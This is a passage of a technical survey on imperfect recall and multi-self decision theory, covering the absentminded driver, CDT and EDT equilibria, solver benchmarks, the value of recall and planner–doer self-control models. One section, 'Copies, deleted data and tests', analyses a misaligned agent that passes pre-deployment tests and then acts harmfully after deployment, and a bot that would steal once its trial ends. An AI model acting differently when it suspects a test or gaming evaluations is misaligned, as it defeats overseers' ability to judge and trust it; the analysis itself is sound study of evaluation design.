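where q is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. For σ = 5, the threshold is about 1.98, ten times the value of k in Witsenhausen's example. Below the threshold, the mover's best strategy is not only nonlinear but also has no simple description. The ratio of new position to old never settles as positions become more extreme, which rules out every formula in a large class of well-behaved functions.

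This theorem corrects an earlier conclusion. *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering, 2025) reports simulations in which the position's variance was ten times the noise's, and nonlinear strategies seemed to beat linear ones for every penalty k² on moving. According to Lu and Li's formula, linear strategies are optimal in this case once k² reaches about 3.8.

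When a team improves one strategy at a time, reaching a point where no member can do better by changing only their own strategy is weak evidence of success. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2020) computes nonlinear strategies from two equations for person-by-person optimality. The linear pair is also person-by-person optimal, so a planner still has to compare the objective values of different solutions. The planner can instead search over the mover's strategy alone, because that strategy determines the best estimate. Zhao and colleagues point out that this search is still difficult because the problem is not convex.

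### Two counts for one help line

The help line with two kinds of call and two keys shows how counting by information sets differs from counting by priors. The employee at the first desk has one prior over the keys but two information sets, one for each kind of call. This employee therefore counts as one agent on Gottwald and Braun's criterion and as two in the agent form. The totals for the whole line depend on how the second step works:

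| Second step | Agents counted by priors | Agents in the agent form |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the key and has one prior | 2 | 4 |
| Sees the key and has a separate prior for each key | 3 | 4 |
| Sees the key, hears the call and has a separate prior for each key | 3 | 6 |

Using separate priors at the second step adds an agent under Gottwald and Braun's criterion but doesn't change the agent form, because no agent gets new information. If the call can be heard at the second step, each of the two information sets there splits into two. This adds two agents to the agent form but none under Gottwald and Braun's criterion, because the priors stay the same.

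Suppose that information processing carries no penalty, the first employee presses keys at random, and the second step gives every caller the billing answer. Half of all callers then get the right answer. In the first two rows, no agent can improve this alone, because the keys carry no information about the calls and changing the key does not change the answer. In the third row, the agents who hear fault calls can start giving the repair answer. Whether the line can get stuck therefore depends on the information available at the second step, not on the number of priors.

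The priors matter once the model penalizes information processing, because separate priors can remove the need to process the key in the second step. This saving does not appear in the agent form, which has the same four agents in the first two rows.

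## When the decision maker forgets

The agent form gives each information set one agent, and on the help line that agent acts at most once per call. Suppose instead that some callers call again and reach an employee who keeps no record of earlier calls. This employee faces the same information set twice in one run of the procedure and cannot tell the two visits apart. Game theorists call this form of imperfect recall *absentmindedness*. It makes the number of agents uncertain again, because a modeller can treat the visits as one agent acting twice or as two agents acting once each.

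### The absentminded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver in a bar plans the trip home. Leaving the highway at the first exit earns 0, leaving at the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1. The two exits look alike, and the driver cannot remember passing the first, so any plan must treat both the same way. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, so the driver decides to continue.

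The driver reconsiders the plan on reaching a junction. Under this plan, the junction is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. The plan now looks wrong, even though the driver's preferences haven't changed and the driver has learned nothing new, since a junction was certain to come.

Randomising helps, but it does not remove the conflict. A driver who continues with probability c earns 4c(1 − c) + c² on average, which is highest at c = ⅔, where it equals 4/3. (In decision problems without absentmindedness, some strategy that does not randomise does at least as well as any that does.) Under this plan the driver always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so a driver at a junction is at the first one with probability 3/5. If the driver could then choose a new c for the rest of the trip, the best choice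 would be ⅓. The only plan the driver would not want to change at a junction is c = 4/9, which earns only about 1.19.

The conflict disappears if the driver controls only the current turn. With c = ⅔, exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first junction and 1 at the second, and their probability-weighted average is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to deviate. Aumann, Hart and Perry conclude in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox.

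The economist Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents who are equally likely to act first and who take each other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, point out that this adds an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. It earns 4 if the agent who continues acts first and 0 otherwise. The average of 2 is more than the original driver can earn with any plan, because two agents can behave differently at junctions that look the same to one driver. Piccione and Rubinstein see no single right analysis. They think the usual description of a decision problem leaves out whether a player at one junction can control what happens at the next, which matters here.

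Control over later choices can even replace the missing memory. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, discuss a game in which chance moves left or right and the player sees the move. The player can stop and earn 2, or go on, forget the move and try to name it. A correct answer earns 3 after left and 4 after right, while a wrong answer loses 6 after left and 2 after right. The best plan is to stop after left, but go on after right and say "right", which earns 3 on average. However, a player who sees left would rather go on and say "left". If the player could switch plans only after seeing left, the answer would be correct after both moves. The switch would carry the forgotten information, even though the player cannot tell the two cases apart when answering. Halpern and Pass therefore have the player commit in advance to a strategy that treats indistinguishable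 points alike.

### One visit or every visit

A driver with three junctions shows more clearly what is at stake in splitting a player. In the version used by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, the first two exits earn 0, the third earns 10, and driving past all three earns 1. A driver who continues with probability c earns

U(c) = 10c²(1 − c) + c³ = 10c² − 9c³

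The slope of this function is 20c − 27c², which is zero at c = 0 and c = 20/27 ≈ 0.74. The best plan is c = 20/27, with a payoff of about 1.83. Always continuing earns 1, and always exiting earns 0, the lowest payoff of any plan.

Suppose the driver has nevertheless planned always to exit, and reconsiders at a junction. It must be the first junction, since the plan never leads further. If the driver continues once and then returns to the plan, the trip ends at the second exit and still earns 0. Changing the choice at a single visit therefore gains nothing, but changing it at every visit can help, since continuing with probability ½ at each junction earns 1.375.

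Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), a player considers only what a choice brings about. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the player also considers what the choice indicates about their own behaviour in an identical situation. A strategy is a *CDT equilibrium* if no internal agent wants to change it when the change applies to one visit only, and an *EDT equilibrium* if none wants to change it when the change applies to every visit to that agent's information set. Always exiting is therefore a CDT equilibrium but not an EDT equilibrium, as *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows with slightly different payoffs.

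Formally, let π be a strategy and U(π) its expected payoff before the procedure starts. In an EDT equilibrium, no information set I has a probability distribution over its actions that would raise U(π) if the player used it at I and followed π everywhere else. In a CDT equilibrium, every action that π uses at I has the highest value of

Σ_h P(h|π) U(π|h,a)

The sum runs over all points h in the information set, P(h|π) is the probability of reaching h, and U(π|h,a) is the expected payoff from taking action a once at h and following π afterwards.

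The two definitions imply different numbers of agents. EDT has one agent per information set, and that agent may act several times, so the driver counts as a single agent. Under CDT each visit has its own agent, so the driver counts as up to three. If no information set can come up twice in one run, the two definitions give the same number of agents and the same equilibria.

### Beliefs about one's position

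An agent that considers a change also needs beliefs about which junction it has reached. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) pairs each decision theory with its own rule for forming these beliefs. CDT is paired with *generalised thirding*, which counts visits. In a hundred trips with c = 20/27, the driver reaches the first junction 100 times, the second about 74 times and the third about 55 times, so the probability of being at the first is about 100/229. EDT is paired with *generalised double halving*, which weights each whole trip by its probability, however many junctions it includes, and then divides that probability equally among those junctions.

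| Rule | First junction | Second junction | Third junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised thirding (with CDT) | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Generalised double halving (with EDT) | 54% | 28% | 18% |

The names come from the *Sleeping Beauty problem*, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of an earlier waking. On waking, "thirders" give the single-waking outcome a probability of ⅓ and "halvers" give it ½.

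The wrong pairing can cost money. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar case, retold here with two roads. A coin decides whether a driver travels a road with one junction or a road with two, and all the junctions look alike. At every junction someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 on the short road and costs $1 on the long one. A driver with halving beliefs who judges each bet by itself will always accept, since the two roads seem equally likely. But on the long road the driver accepts twice and loses $2, so the average loss across both roads is 45 cents per trip.

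Either of the proper pairings avoids this loss. An EDT driver with halving beliefs takes into account that accepting the bet once on the long road means accepting it twice. A CDT driver with thirding beliefs judges each bet by itself but gives the short road a probability of ⅓. Each driver therefore counts the extra visit once, the EDT driver in the consequences of accepting and the CDT driver in the probabilities.

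### How the solutions are related

Every ex ante optimal strategy is an EDT equilibrium, because no change to an optimal strategy can improve it, including a change at a single information set. Every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium, because an EDT equilibrium rules out gains from any change at one information set, while a CDT equilibrium only rules out gains from the direct effect of small changes.

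A game by Tewolde and colleagues shows that neither statement holds in reverse. At one information set, the player chooses left, right or stop. Left leads back to the same information set, and right leads to a second one with the options X and Y. The player earns 5 for choosing left, then right, then X, 1 for choosing right immediately and then Y, and 0 otherwise. If the probabilities of left, right and X are l, r and x, the expected payoff is 5lrx + r(1 − x).

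| Strategy | Payoff | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Ex ante optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop; X if asked | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Right; then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Left or right with probability ½ each; then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A player who always stops would need to go both left and right to earn anything, so changing the action at one visit doesn't help. The player who goes right and then chooses Y instead fails to coordinate between information sets, a problem that also affects players who are not absentminded.

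### Payoffs as polynomials

The payoff function of every finite decision tree is a polynomial, like the ones above. The probability of each ending is the product of the action probabilities on the path to it, and the expected payoff is the sum of these products, each weighted by the payoff at that ending. An information set that comes up three times on one path contributes a third power, as in the driver's c³.

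Conversely, a modeller can build a tree for any polynomial. For 2x²y − 3xyz, chance first picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks the first, the player must say "yes" twice at information set x and once at y to earn 4. If it picks the second, saying "yes" once each at x, y and z earns −6. Any "no" ends the game with 0. When x, y and z are the probabilities of saying "yes" at those information sets, the expected payoff is exactly the polynomial. Finding an ex ante optimal strategy is therefore as general a problem as maximising a polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1.

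Tewolde and colleagues proved that the CDT equilibria are exactly the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points* of the payoff function, where no small permitted change has a positive first-order effect. CDT considers changes at one visit with the other visit left alone, and the slope of the payoff function adds up the gains from these changes. If both factors in c × c rise slightly, for example, the total change is approximately the effect of raising only the first plus the effect of raising only the second. A KKT point can be a local maximum, but it can also be a local minimum where the slope is zero, as it is for the driver who always exits.

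In games with several players, this weak requirement guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Lambert and colleagues add a policeman to the driver with two exits. The driver is now fleeing and continues at each exit with probability p. The policeman waits at the first exit with probability q and otherwise further along the highway, while a camera catches anyone who takes the second exit. The driver escapes with probability

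p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For any q between 0 and 1, this is a valley-shaped function of p, so the driver's best response is always to exit or always to continue. The policeman can counter either strategy, and the driver then wants to switch. So there is no Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where each player responds optimally to the other. There is no EDT equilibrium either, since the driver has only one information set.

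A CDT equilibrium exists at p ≈ 0.62 and q ≈ 0.45, where the driver escapes 38% of the time. But this p gives the driver the lowest possible chance of escape against that policeman. Always taking the first exit would raise it to 55%. The equilibrium exists because an agent that can change its choice at only one visit gains nothing by doing so.

### How hard the solutions are to find

With perfect recall, an algorithm can find an ex ante optimal strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, deciding whether any strategy reaches a given payoff, even approximately, is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard even without absentmindedness, in trees only three moves deep with three actions per information set.

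Equilibria are easier to find, because an algorithm can start with any strategy and keep improving it until no further improvement is possible. The complexity classes *PLS* and *CLS* contain problems of this kind, in which a solution always exists but may take an extremely large number of steps to reach. PLS covers local search, and CLS covers the special case of search over a continuous space. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, the difficulty for a single player is as follows.

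| Task | Very high precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a given payoff is possible | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

The entries for EDT assume a fixed limit on the number of actions per information set. Without that limit, no efficient algorithm can achieve even moderate precision if a standard assumption of complexity theory holds. CDT equilibria are also easier to check, because this only requires testing each single action at each information set, whereas a check for EDT has to consider every way of mixing the actions. Finding some equilibrium is much easier than finding a good one. Tewolde and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium of either kind reaches a given payoff.

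### Searching in practice

Until recently, researchers had studied such problems mostly on paper. Tewolde and colleagues built a set of 61 test problems, with up to 23 million points per tree in the examples they list, from three families:

- **Simulation problems.** An agent may face several tests before deployment and cannot tell a test from the real thing.
- **Detection problems.** The player searches a network for groups of suitable candidates, such as patients, but has to forget every unsuitable candidate it has examined. The result resembles the game Battleship for a player who forgets all misses.
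- **Random problems.** The program draws the shape of the tree, the information sets and the payoffs at random.

They compared a commercial solver, Gurobi, with methods that look only for CDT equilibria. *Projected gradient descent* moves the strategy a fixed step in the direction that improves the payoff fastest, then, if necessary, returns it to valid probabilities. AMSGrad is a variant that adapts the step size. *Regret matching*, known from poker programs, keeps a running total for each action of how much better it would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. A version called RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero after each round.

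The driver with three junctions shows how RM⁺ works. Suppose c starts at ½. Adding up the value of a one-visit change over the three junctions, weighted by the chance of reaching each, gives 5.75 for continuing and 2.5 for exiting, and the current mixture averages 4.125. Continuing therefore has a regret of 1.625, and exiting has a negative regret, which RM⁺ sets to zero, so the driver always continues in the next round. Exiting now has a regret of 7, so the probability of continuing drops to 1.625/(1.625 + 7) ≈ 0.19. The following rounds give 0.38, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.74, which is almost the best value of 20/27.

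| Out of 61 problems | Gurobi | Gradient descent | AMSGrad | Regret matching | RM⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converged within the limits | 17 | 44 | 60 | 51 | 55 |
| Matched the best payoff found by any method | 22 | 27 | 37 | 43 | 43 |

Gurobi guarantees an optimal strategy if it finishes, but it did not finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 points or on other problems with more than about 20,000. On a detection problem with 1,800 points, Gurobi took 2 minutes and 40 seconds and regret matching took 0.03 seconds. On a simulation problem with 4 million points, RM⁺ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45 minutes.

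Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently beats gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. Its lead over AMSGrad is less clear, since AMSGrad converged on more problems and was sometimes much faster. However, AMSGrad's results are the best of 27 settings for each problem, while regret matching needs no tuning. There was also little theory to explain regret matching's success. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that there had been no guarantee that it would approach a KKT point at all, and Tewolde and colleagues report that later work has established RM⁺ as a sound method for such problems.

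In the examples Tewolde and colleagues list, the faster methods found an optimal strategy whenever Gurobi's result made it possible to check, but those were the smaller problems. On a random problem with 24,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time with a payoff of 0.72, and none of the listed alternatives got above 0.68. They also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching settle on a strategy arbitrarily far below the best one.

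### What memory is worth

Berker and colleagues (2024) define the *value of recall* as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. Perfect recall restores only what the player once knew. In one of their examples, a forgetful player earns at most 2/3, and perfect recall raises this to 3/2, so the value of recall is 2.25. The player would earn 2 if it could also see a chance event it had never observed, but that gain would not be due to memory.

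A player that plans its whole strategy loses by forgetting only if there are chance events or absentmindedness, and Berker and colleagues derive a limit on the loss from each. The loss from absentmindedness depends on how hard it is to follow a particular path when every visit must use the same probabilities. To reach the third exit, the driver has to continue twice and then exit. The best probability of continuing for this is c = ⅔, which succeeds (⅔)² × ⅓ ≈ 15% of the time and earns 1.48 on average from that exit alone. With perfect recall the driver would earn 10, so the value of recall is at most 10/1.48 = 6.75. The actual value is 10/1.83, or about 5.5.

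The loss can grow quickly with the number of visits. Berker and colleagues describe a player who must choose left several times and then right the same number of times, but whose memory resets after every choice. The best strategy is to toss a coin each time, which succeeds once in 16 attempts with four choices and once in 1,024 with ten.

For chance events, the limit measures how many outcomes the player may have to respond to. If a tree has a single chance event with ten outcomes, memory can multiply the payoff by at most ten. When a tree has both chance events and absentmindedness, the overall limit is the product of the two. If a designer can restore only part of a player's memory, choosing the most useful part is NP-hard, even with a tool that instantly finds the optimal strategy for any given memory.

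Someone deciding what a system may remember often doesn't know the payoffs yet. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask for the most that extra information could be worth under any possible payoffs, in problems without absentmindedness. The answer depends on which good outcomes conflict, meaning that no single strategy can aim for both without the information. For instance, suppose that chance picks one of five equally likely cases, arranged in a ring, and that each case needs a response that conflicts with those of its two neighbours. A strategy can handle at most two cases without the information and all five with it, so the information is worth a factor of 5/2.

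Finding this maximum is NP-complete for perfect information, if the player starts with perfect recall. For recall it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder. When the maximum is small, though, it guarantees that a privacy rule that makes a system forget can reduce the system's performance by only a limited amount, whatever its task.

### When better memory hurts

A single player that chooses its whole strategy can always ignore a memory, so recall cannot lower its best payoff. Recall can lower it when others respond to what the player remembers. In an example by Berker and colleagues, Alice considers giving a small sum to an investment bot called Bobble, starting with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice receives a small compensation. If it cooperates, it gains access to her money and can either multiply it for both of them or steal it.

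A forgetful Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over. If it tried to cheat, it would probably be caught during the trial, so it does best to cooperate throughout, and Alice can trust it. With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate during the trial and then steal the money. Alice would foresee this and walk away, leaving both worse off. The loss can be an arbitrarily large share of what they would have earned.

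### Copies, deleted data and tests

Tewolde and colleagues argue that the assumption of forgetting fits several kinds of AI system, even though computers can store almost anything. They also argue that a designer knows exactly what a system forgets, which we rarely know about a person.

One kind of forgetful decision maker is a program that runs as many copies. Suppose a recommendation system runs separately on thousands of phones and reports back once a day. Each copy acts without knowing what the others have done, so a modeller can treat them all as one player that returns repeatedly to the same information set with no memory of its other visits. Without that memory, the player may need to randomise. If every copy followed the same fixed rule, all users would see the same content, and the company would learn little about what they like. A player with perfect recall never needs to randomise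 for this reason.

Other systems forget because they have to protect private data. One example is a driving assistant that takes over when a person makes a serious mistake. It has to judge how well the person drives in general but is not allowed to store information about them. Tewolde and colleagues add the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may be willing to reveal their HIV status only if the system deletes what it learns about unsuitable candidates. Forgetting could also help an inventor who has to reveal an idea to get funding but fears that the investor will steal it. An AI agent could assess the idea on the investor's behalf and then forget it.

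Tests in simulation also depend on forgetting. Developers want to know how an agent will behave after deployment, so the agent must not be able to tell a test from reality or remember that it has already passed one. Emissions tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars were misleading because the cars' software recognised the tests and changed how the cars ran.

In a simple problem from the benchmark, a misaligned agent earns 10 for a harmful action after deployment and 1 for the intended action. Before deployment it faces a test with probability 4/5 and, if it passes, another with the same probability. A harmful action in a test ends the game with 0. If the agent chooses the intended action with probability g, its payoff is

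(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)

The best value of g is about 0.55, which earns 2.43. The agent then reaches deployment and does harm there about 22% of the time. An agent that recognised the tests would pass them all, do harm every time and earn 10.

Always choosing the harmful action earns 2 and is a CDT equilibrium. An agent that chose the intended action at only one visit would gain little from passing a single test, since it would probably fail the next, and it would lose 9 if that visit was the real deployment. Always choosing the harmful action is not an EDT equilibrium, because choosing the intended action about half the time at every visit earns more. How often an agent behaves well can therefore depend on whether it treats its other copies' choices as fixed or as changing with its own, even with the same payoffs and tests.

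## Internal agents that want different things

In the agent form, every internal agent receives the player's payoff, so a poor result comes from missing information or poor coordination. Many conflicts inside one decision maker arise instead because the internal agents want different things. Someone who sets an alarm for six and switches it off when it rings still remembers the plan, but wants something different than they did the night before. The two agencies in Milwaukee similarly wanted different things from the same playgrounds.

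### Selves at different times

Suppose doing a task lowers a person's utility by 6 that day and raises it by 8 the day after. The person gives full weight to what happens today and half weight to everything later. On the day before the task, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so the task is worth −6/2 + 8/2 = 1 and the person plans to do it. On the day itself, the loss is immediate, so the task is worth −6 + 8/2 = −2 and the person skips it. If the task could wait, the person could plan every day to do it the next day and never start.

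The economist Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in 1955. As Shefrin and Thaler (1978) explain in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Strotz found that people keep to their original plan only if they discount the future exponentially, meaning that each further day of delay reduces an event's weight by the same proportion. If the weight halves every day, the task is worth −3 + 2 = −1 the day before and −2 on the day, so the person never plans to do it. Strotz suspected that most people discount steeply between now and later, but much less between two later dates. He compared a person's successive selves to a family of brothers. The oldest controls the income from an estate for one year and then dies, and the next brother takes over.

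A person who foresees the reversal can commit in advance. For example, they might give a friend a deposit of 3, which the friend returns on the day only if they do the task. They would then lose 3 by skipping the task but only a net 2 by doing it, so they do it. The earlier self gets the result it planned, but the later self ends up with −2 instead of the 0 it could have had without the deposit.

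Whether this is an improvement depends on whose preferences count. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner, but prefers meat when dinner comes. Those preferences alone don't determine which he should buy. Committing in advance makes more sense for someone who knows he always orders too much when hungry, because he regards his earlier preference as the right one. "Ex ante optimal" has a clear meaning when all internal agents share a payoff, but otherwise the modeller must first decide which agent's payoff to treat as the player's.

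### A planner and a series of doers

Shefrin and Thaler (1981) answer this by adding an agent. Each period t has a *doer*, who cares only about that period's consumption c_t and gets utility Z_t(c_t) from it. A single *planner* has a utility function V(Z₁, …, Z_T) that covers all periods. The doers share one lifetime budget, so a doer with access to all of it would leave nothing for the others. The planner and the current doer disagree at the same moment, unlike Strotz's selves, who disagree across time.

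The planner is like an employer whose workers have their own aims, and Shefrin and Thaler expect individuals to use the same remedies as organisations. They point to Christmas clubs, savings accounts that for many years paid no interest and restricted withdrawals until the holidays. In standard consumer theory nobody gains by giving up options, so the popularity of these accounts was a puzzle.

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, made the conflict into a game with an exact cost. In every period, a patient long-run self first chooses how much self-control to use, which changes the preferences of that period's short-run self. The short-run self then takes the action it likes best. Both selves value the present in the same way, but only the long-run self cares about the future. The cost of self-control is the utility that the long-run self has to give up to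 make an action the short-run self's favourite. In the simplest version it is proportional to the immediate utility that the person forgoes:

C(a) = γ [max_b u(b) − u(a)]

Here u(a) is the immediate utility of action a, the maximum covers all available actions, and γ measures how hard self-control is.

In the task example, the short-run self compares −6 for doing the task with 0 for skipping it, so doing the task requires self-control, which subtracts 6γ from the task's value. If the long-run self gives tomorrow full weight, the task is worth 8 − 6 − 6γ = 2 − 6γ. If skipping is impossible, there is no temptation to resist and the task is worth 2.

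| γ | Value of doing the task if skipping is possible | What the person does | Value if skipping is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Does it | 2 |
| ¼ | 0.5 | Does it | 2 |
| 1 | −4 | Skips it | 2 |

The person with γ = 1 makes the same choices as the one who gives later events half weight. In general, dividing 8 − 6(1 + γ) by 1 + γ gives −6 + 8/(1 + γ), which is the task's value to someone who weights later events by 1/(1 + γ). Fudenberg and Levine found the same correspondence for unexpected gains in a model of saving.

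At γ = ¼, the two theories make different predictions about paying for a commitment. The corresponding weight is 0.8, and a person with that weight plans the task, does it, and has no reason to pay for a commitment. In the dual-self model, the person also does the task, but would pay up to 1.5 to avoid the struggle by making skipping impossible.

Although the model contains many selves, Fudenberg and Levine proved that its equilibria are equivalent to the solutions of a single decision problem. The long-run self can predict what each short-run self will do, so it only has to maximise

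Σ_t δ^(t−1) [u(a_t) − C(a_t)]

where δ is the weight it gives to each period relative to the one before. The proof requires that enough self-control can induce any action, and that the long-run self can break a short-run self's ties at negligible cost. Fudenberg and Levine accept that one could equally well describe the model as a single self with two interacting subsystems. They also see a practical advantage over models with one present-biased self per period, which often have several equilibria, while the dual-self model usually has one.

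In their savings model, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and the best plan saves a constant share of wealth, δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.9 and γ = 1, the person saves 82% of their wealth each period instead of the 90% they would save without a self-control problem. They can reach 90% by deciding at the bank, where there is nothing to buy, how much to save, and withdrawing only the cash they intend to spend. The short-run self can then spend all of that cash without reducing the person's savings.

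The same model offers an explanation for people's caution about small gambles. The short-run self spends a small win immediately, so the person judges it against the cash in their pocket rather than their lifetime wealth. Fudenberg and Levine calculate that someone who would spend any winnings at once and carries $2,100 or less rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. The same person can still accept favourable gambles for much larger sums, which affect their savings. If the person judged both kinds of gamble against wealth, such caution about $100 would imply absurd caution about gambles for thousands of dollars.

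The number of short-run selves depends on how long the modeller makes a period. If periods in the task example lasted two days, the cost and the payoff would fall in the same one, and the short-run self would do the task willingly. Fudenberg and Levine (2012) acknowledge in *Timing and Self-Control* that the standard model reacts too strongly to the timing of decisions, and even to added periods in which nobody can act. They show that the problem disappears if the short-run self cares somewhat about the future.

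### One tempted agent or two agents in conflict

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer describe temptation without dividing the person at all. Their agent first chooses a set of options and later chooses from that set. It values a set A at

U(A) = max_x [u(x) + v(x)] − max_y v(y)

where x and y are options in A. The function u shows how much the agent would value an option if it were the only one, and v shows how tempting the option is. For the task with γ = ¼, let u be 2 for doing it and 0 for skipping it, and let v be −1.5 for doing it and 0 for skipping it. If both options are available, the set is worth (2 − 1.5) − 0 = 0.5. The agent does the task, and resisting temptation costs it 1.5.

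Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, derived the same value from a conflict between a planner and a doer. The doer cares only about v and the planner about u + v. Each spends effort to get its way, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the person does the task, the planner gains 0.5 and the doer loses 1.5. In equilibrium their efforts are proportional to these stakes, so the doer wins three times out of four. The choice between doing and skipping the task, judged by u on the day before, is therefore worth ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0 = 0.5.

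This works for every set of options. If x is the planner's favourite and y the doer's, the doer wins with probability

[v(y) − v(x)] / [u(x) − u(y)]

The expected loss from giving in is this probability times u(x) − u(y), which equals v(y) − v(x), the cost of self-control in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. The two models therefore rank all sets of options the same way. Someone who observes only which temptations a person removes in advance cannot tell whether that person is one tempted agent or two agents in conflict.

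The models differ in what happens later. The tempted agent does the task every time and suffers from the effort of resisting, while the person with a planner and a doer does it only one time in four, so an observer who saw many such days could tell the models apart. The equivalence also depends on leaving the planner's and the doer's effort out of the earlier valuation. Their effort in the example totals 0.375 units, and subtracting it would lower the value from 0.5 to 0.125. Bénabou and Pycia justify the omission by assuming that, beforehand, the person cares only about which option wins.

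Their version can also represent cues, such as the smell of food. A cue that doubles the effect of the doer's effort raises the odds of giving in from 3:1 to 6:1, even though the options stay the same. *Modelling Internal Commitment Mechanisms and Self-Control* (Benhabib and Bisin, 2004) proposes a related division, in which a person can use either automatic processes that give in to temptation or control processes that are immune to it.

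Fudenberg and Levine's model with a proportional cost also satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. But Fudenberg and Levine doubt that the cost is proportional, because experiments show that people resist temptation less well when they have to do another mental task at the same time. If self-control draws on a limited resource, each additional unit of self-control costs more than the last, and the model no longer satisfies the axioms. This evidence can rule out a formula for the cost, but it can't show whether there are one or two agents, because a single agent could just as easily have a limited resource.

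### A committee with vetoes

In the planner–doer models, one internal agent gets its way, but the members of a *subagent committee* have different utility functions and the player changes course only if they all agree. Wentworth (2019) argues in *Why Subagents?* that such a committee naturally describes many players whose preferences do not fit any single utility function.

In Wentworth's example, a player likes pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms better than plain cheese pizza, and likes pizza with both toppings best. When the player has pepperoni, they won't swap it for mushrooms, and when they have mushrooms, they won't swap them for pepperoni. No utility function over pizzas explains this. If pepperoni had the higher utility, the player would give up mushrooms for it, and if the two were equal, a small bribe would be enough for a swap in either direction. A committee of two can explain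 it:

| | Cheese | Pepperoni | Mushrooms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the pepperoni member | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for the mushroom member | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each member vetoes any swap that lowers their utility, so the committee accepts a swap from cheese to anything else but never one between pepperoni and mushrooms. Nobody can exploit the committee by charging it for a series of swaps that ends with its original pizza, because at least one of those swaps would lower some member's utility, and that member would veto it.

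Wentworth extends this to any player who has a finite number of options and whose preferences contain no cycles. The smallest committee that reproduces these preferences has as many members as their *order dimension*. This is the number of separate scales needed to place the options so that one is preferred to another exactly when it is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. This minimum depends only on what the player prefers, not on priors or information sets, but a larger committee can make the same choices. For example, adding a third member who counts toppings would change nothing, because that member would never veto a swap that the other two accept.

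Wentworth uses committees mainly to account for preferences that depend on the past. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after visiting Washington, but the reverse after visiting Philadelphia. A modeller can represent this by splitting New York into two states, one for each route. The person can never swap one of these states for the other, so their choices never reveal a preference between them. Markets have a similar hidden state, the distribution of wealth among traders, who will not give up their own wealth to change it. Wentworth suggests that human behaviour also resembles the choices of a committee, but leaves open how to extend the argument to uncertain outcomes. Kaj Sotala, in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, likewise attributes weakness of will to disagreement between subagents, but his subagents compete with bids of different strengths instead of each having a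 veto.

The pizza player's preferences are *incomplete*. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) uses a small improvement to distinguish this kind of *preferential gap* from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls such an improvement a *sweetening* and a small change for the worse a *souring*.

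### Contracts between the members

Wentworth later rejected the conclusion that committees are a stable alternative to a single utility function. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) reports that Wentworth and David Lorell now argue that incomplete preferences lead a decision maker to follow strategies that are worse by its own standards than others it could choose, and that the members of a committee would notice this and sign a contract to avoid them.

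In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John likes pepperoni best, then mushrooms, then anchovies. David likes anchovies best, then pepperoni, then mushrooms. Both prefer pepperoni to mushrooms, but John vetoes swapping mushrooms for anchovies, and David vetoes swapping anchovies for pepperoni. If these are the only swaps on offer, they can't get from mushrooms to pepperoni unless each gives up one veto.

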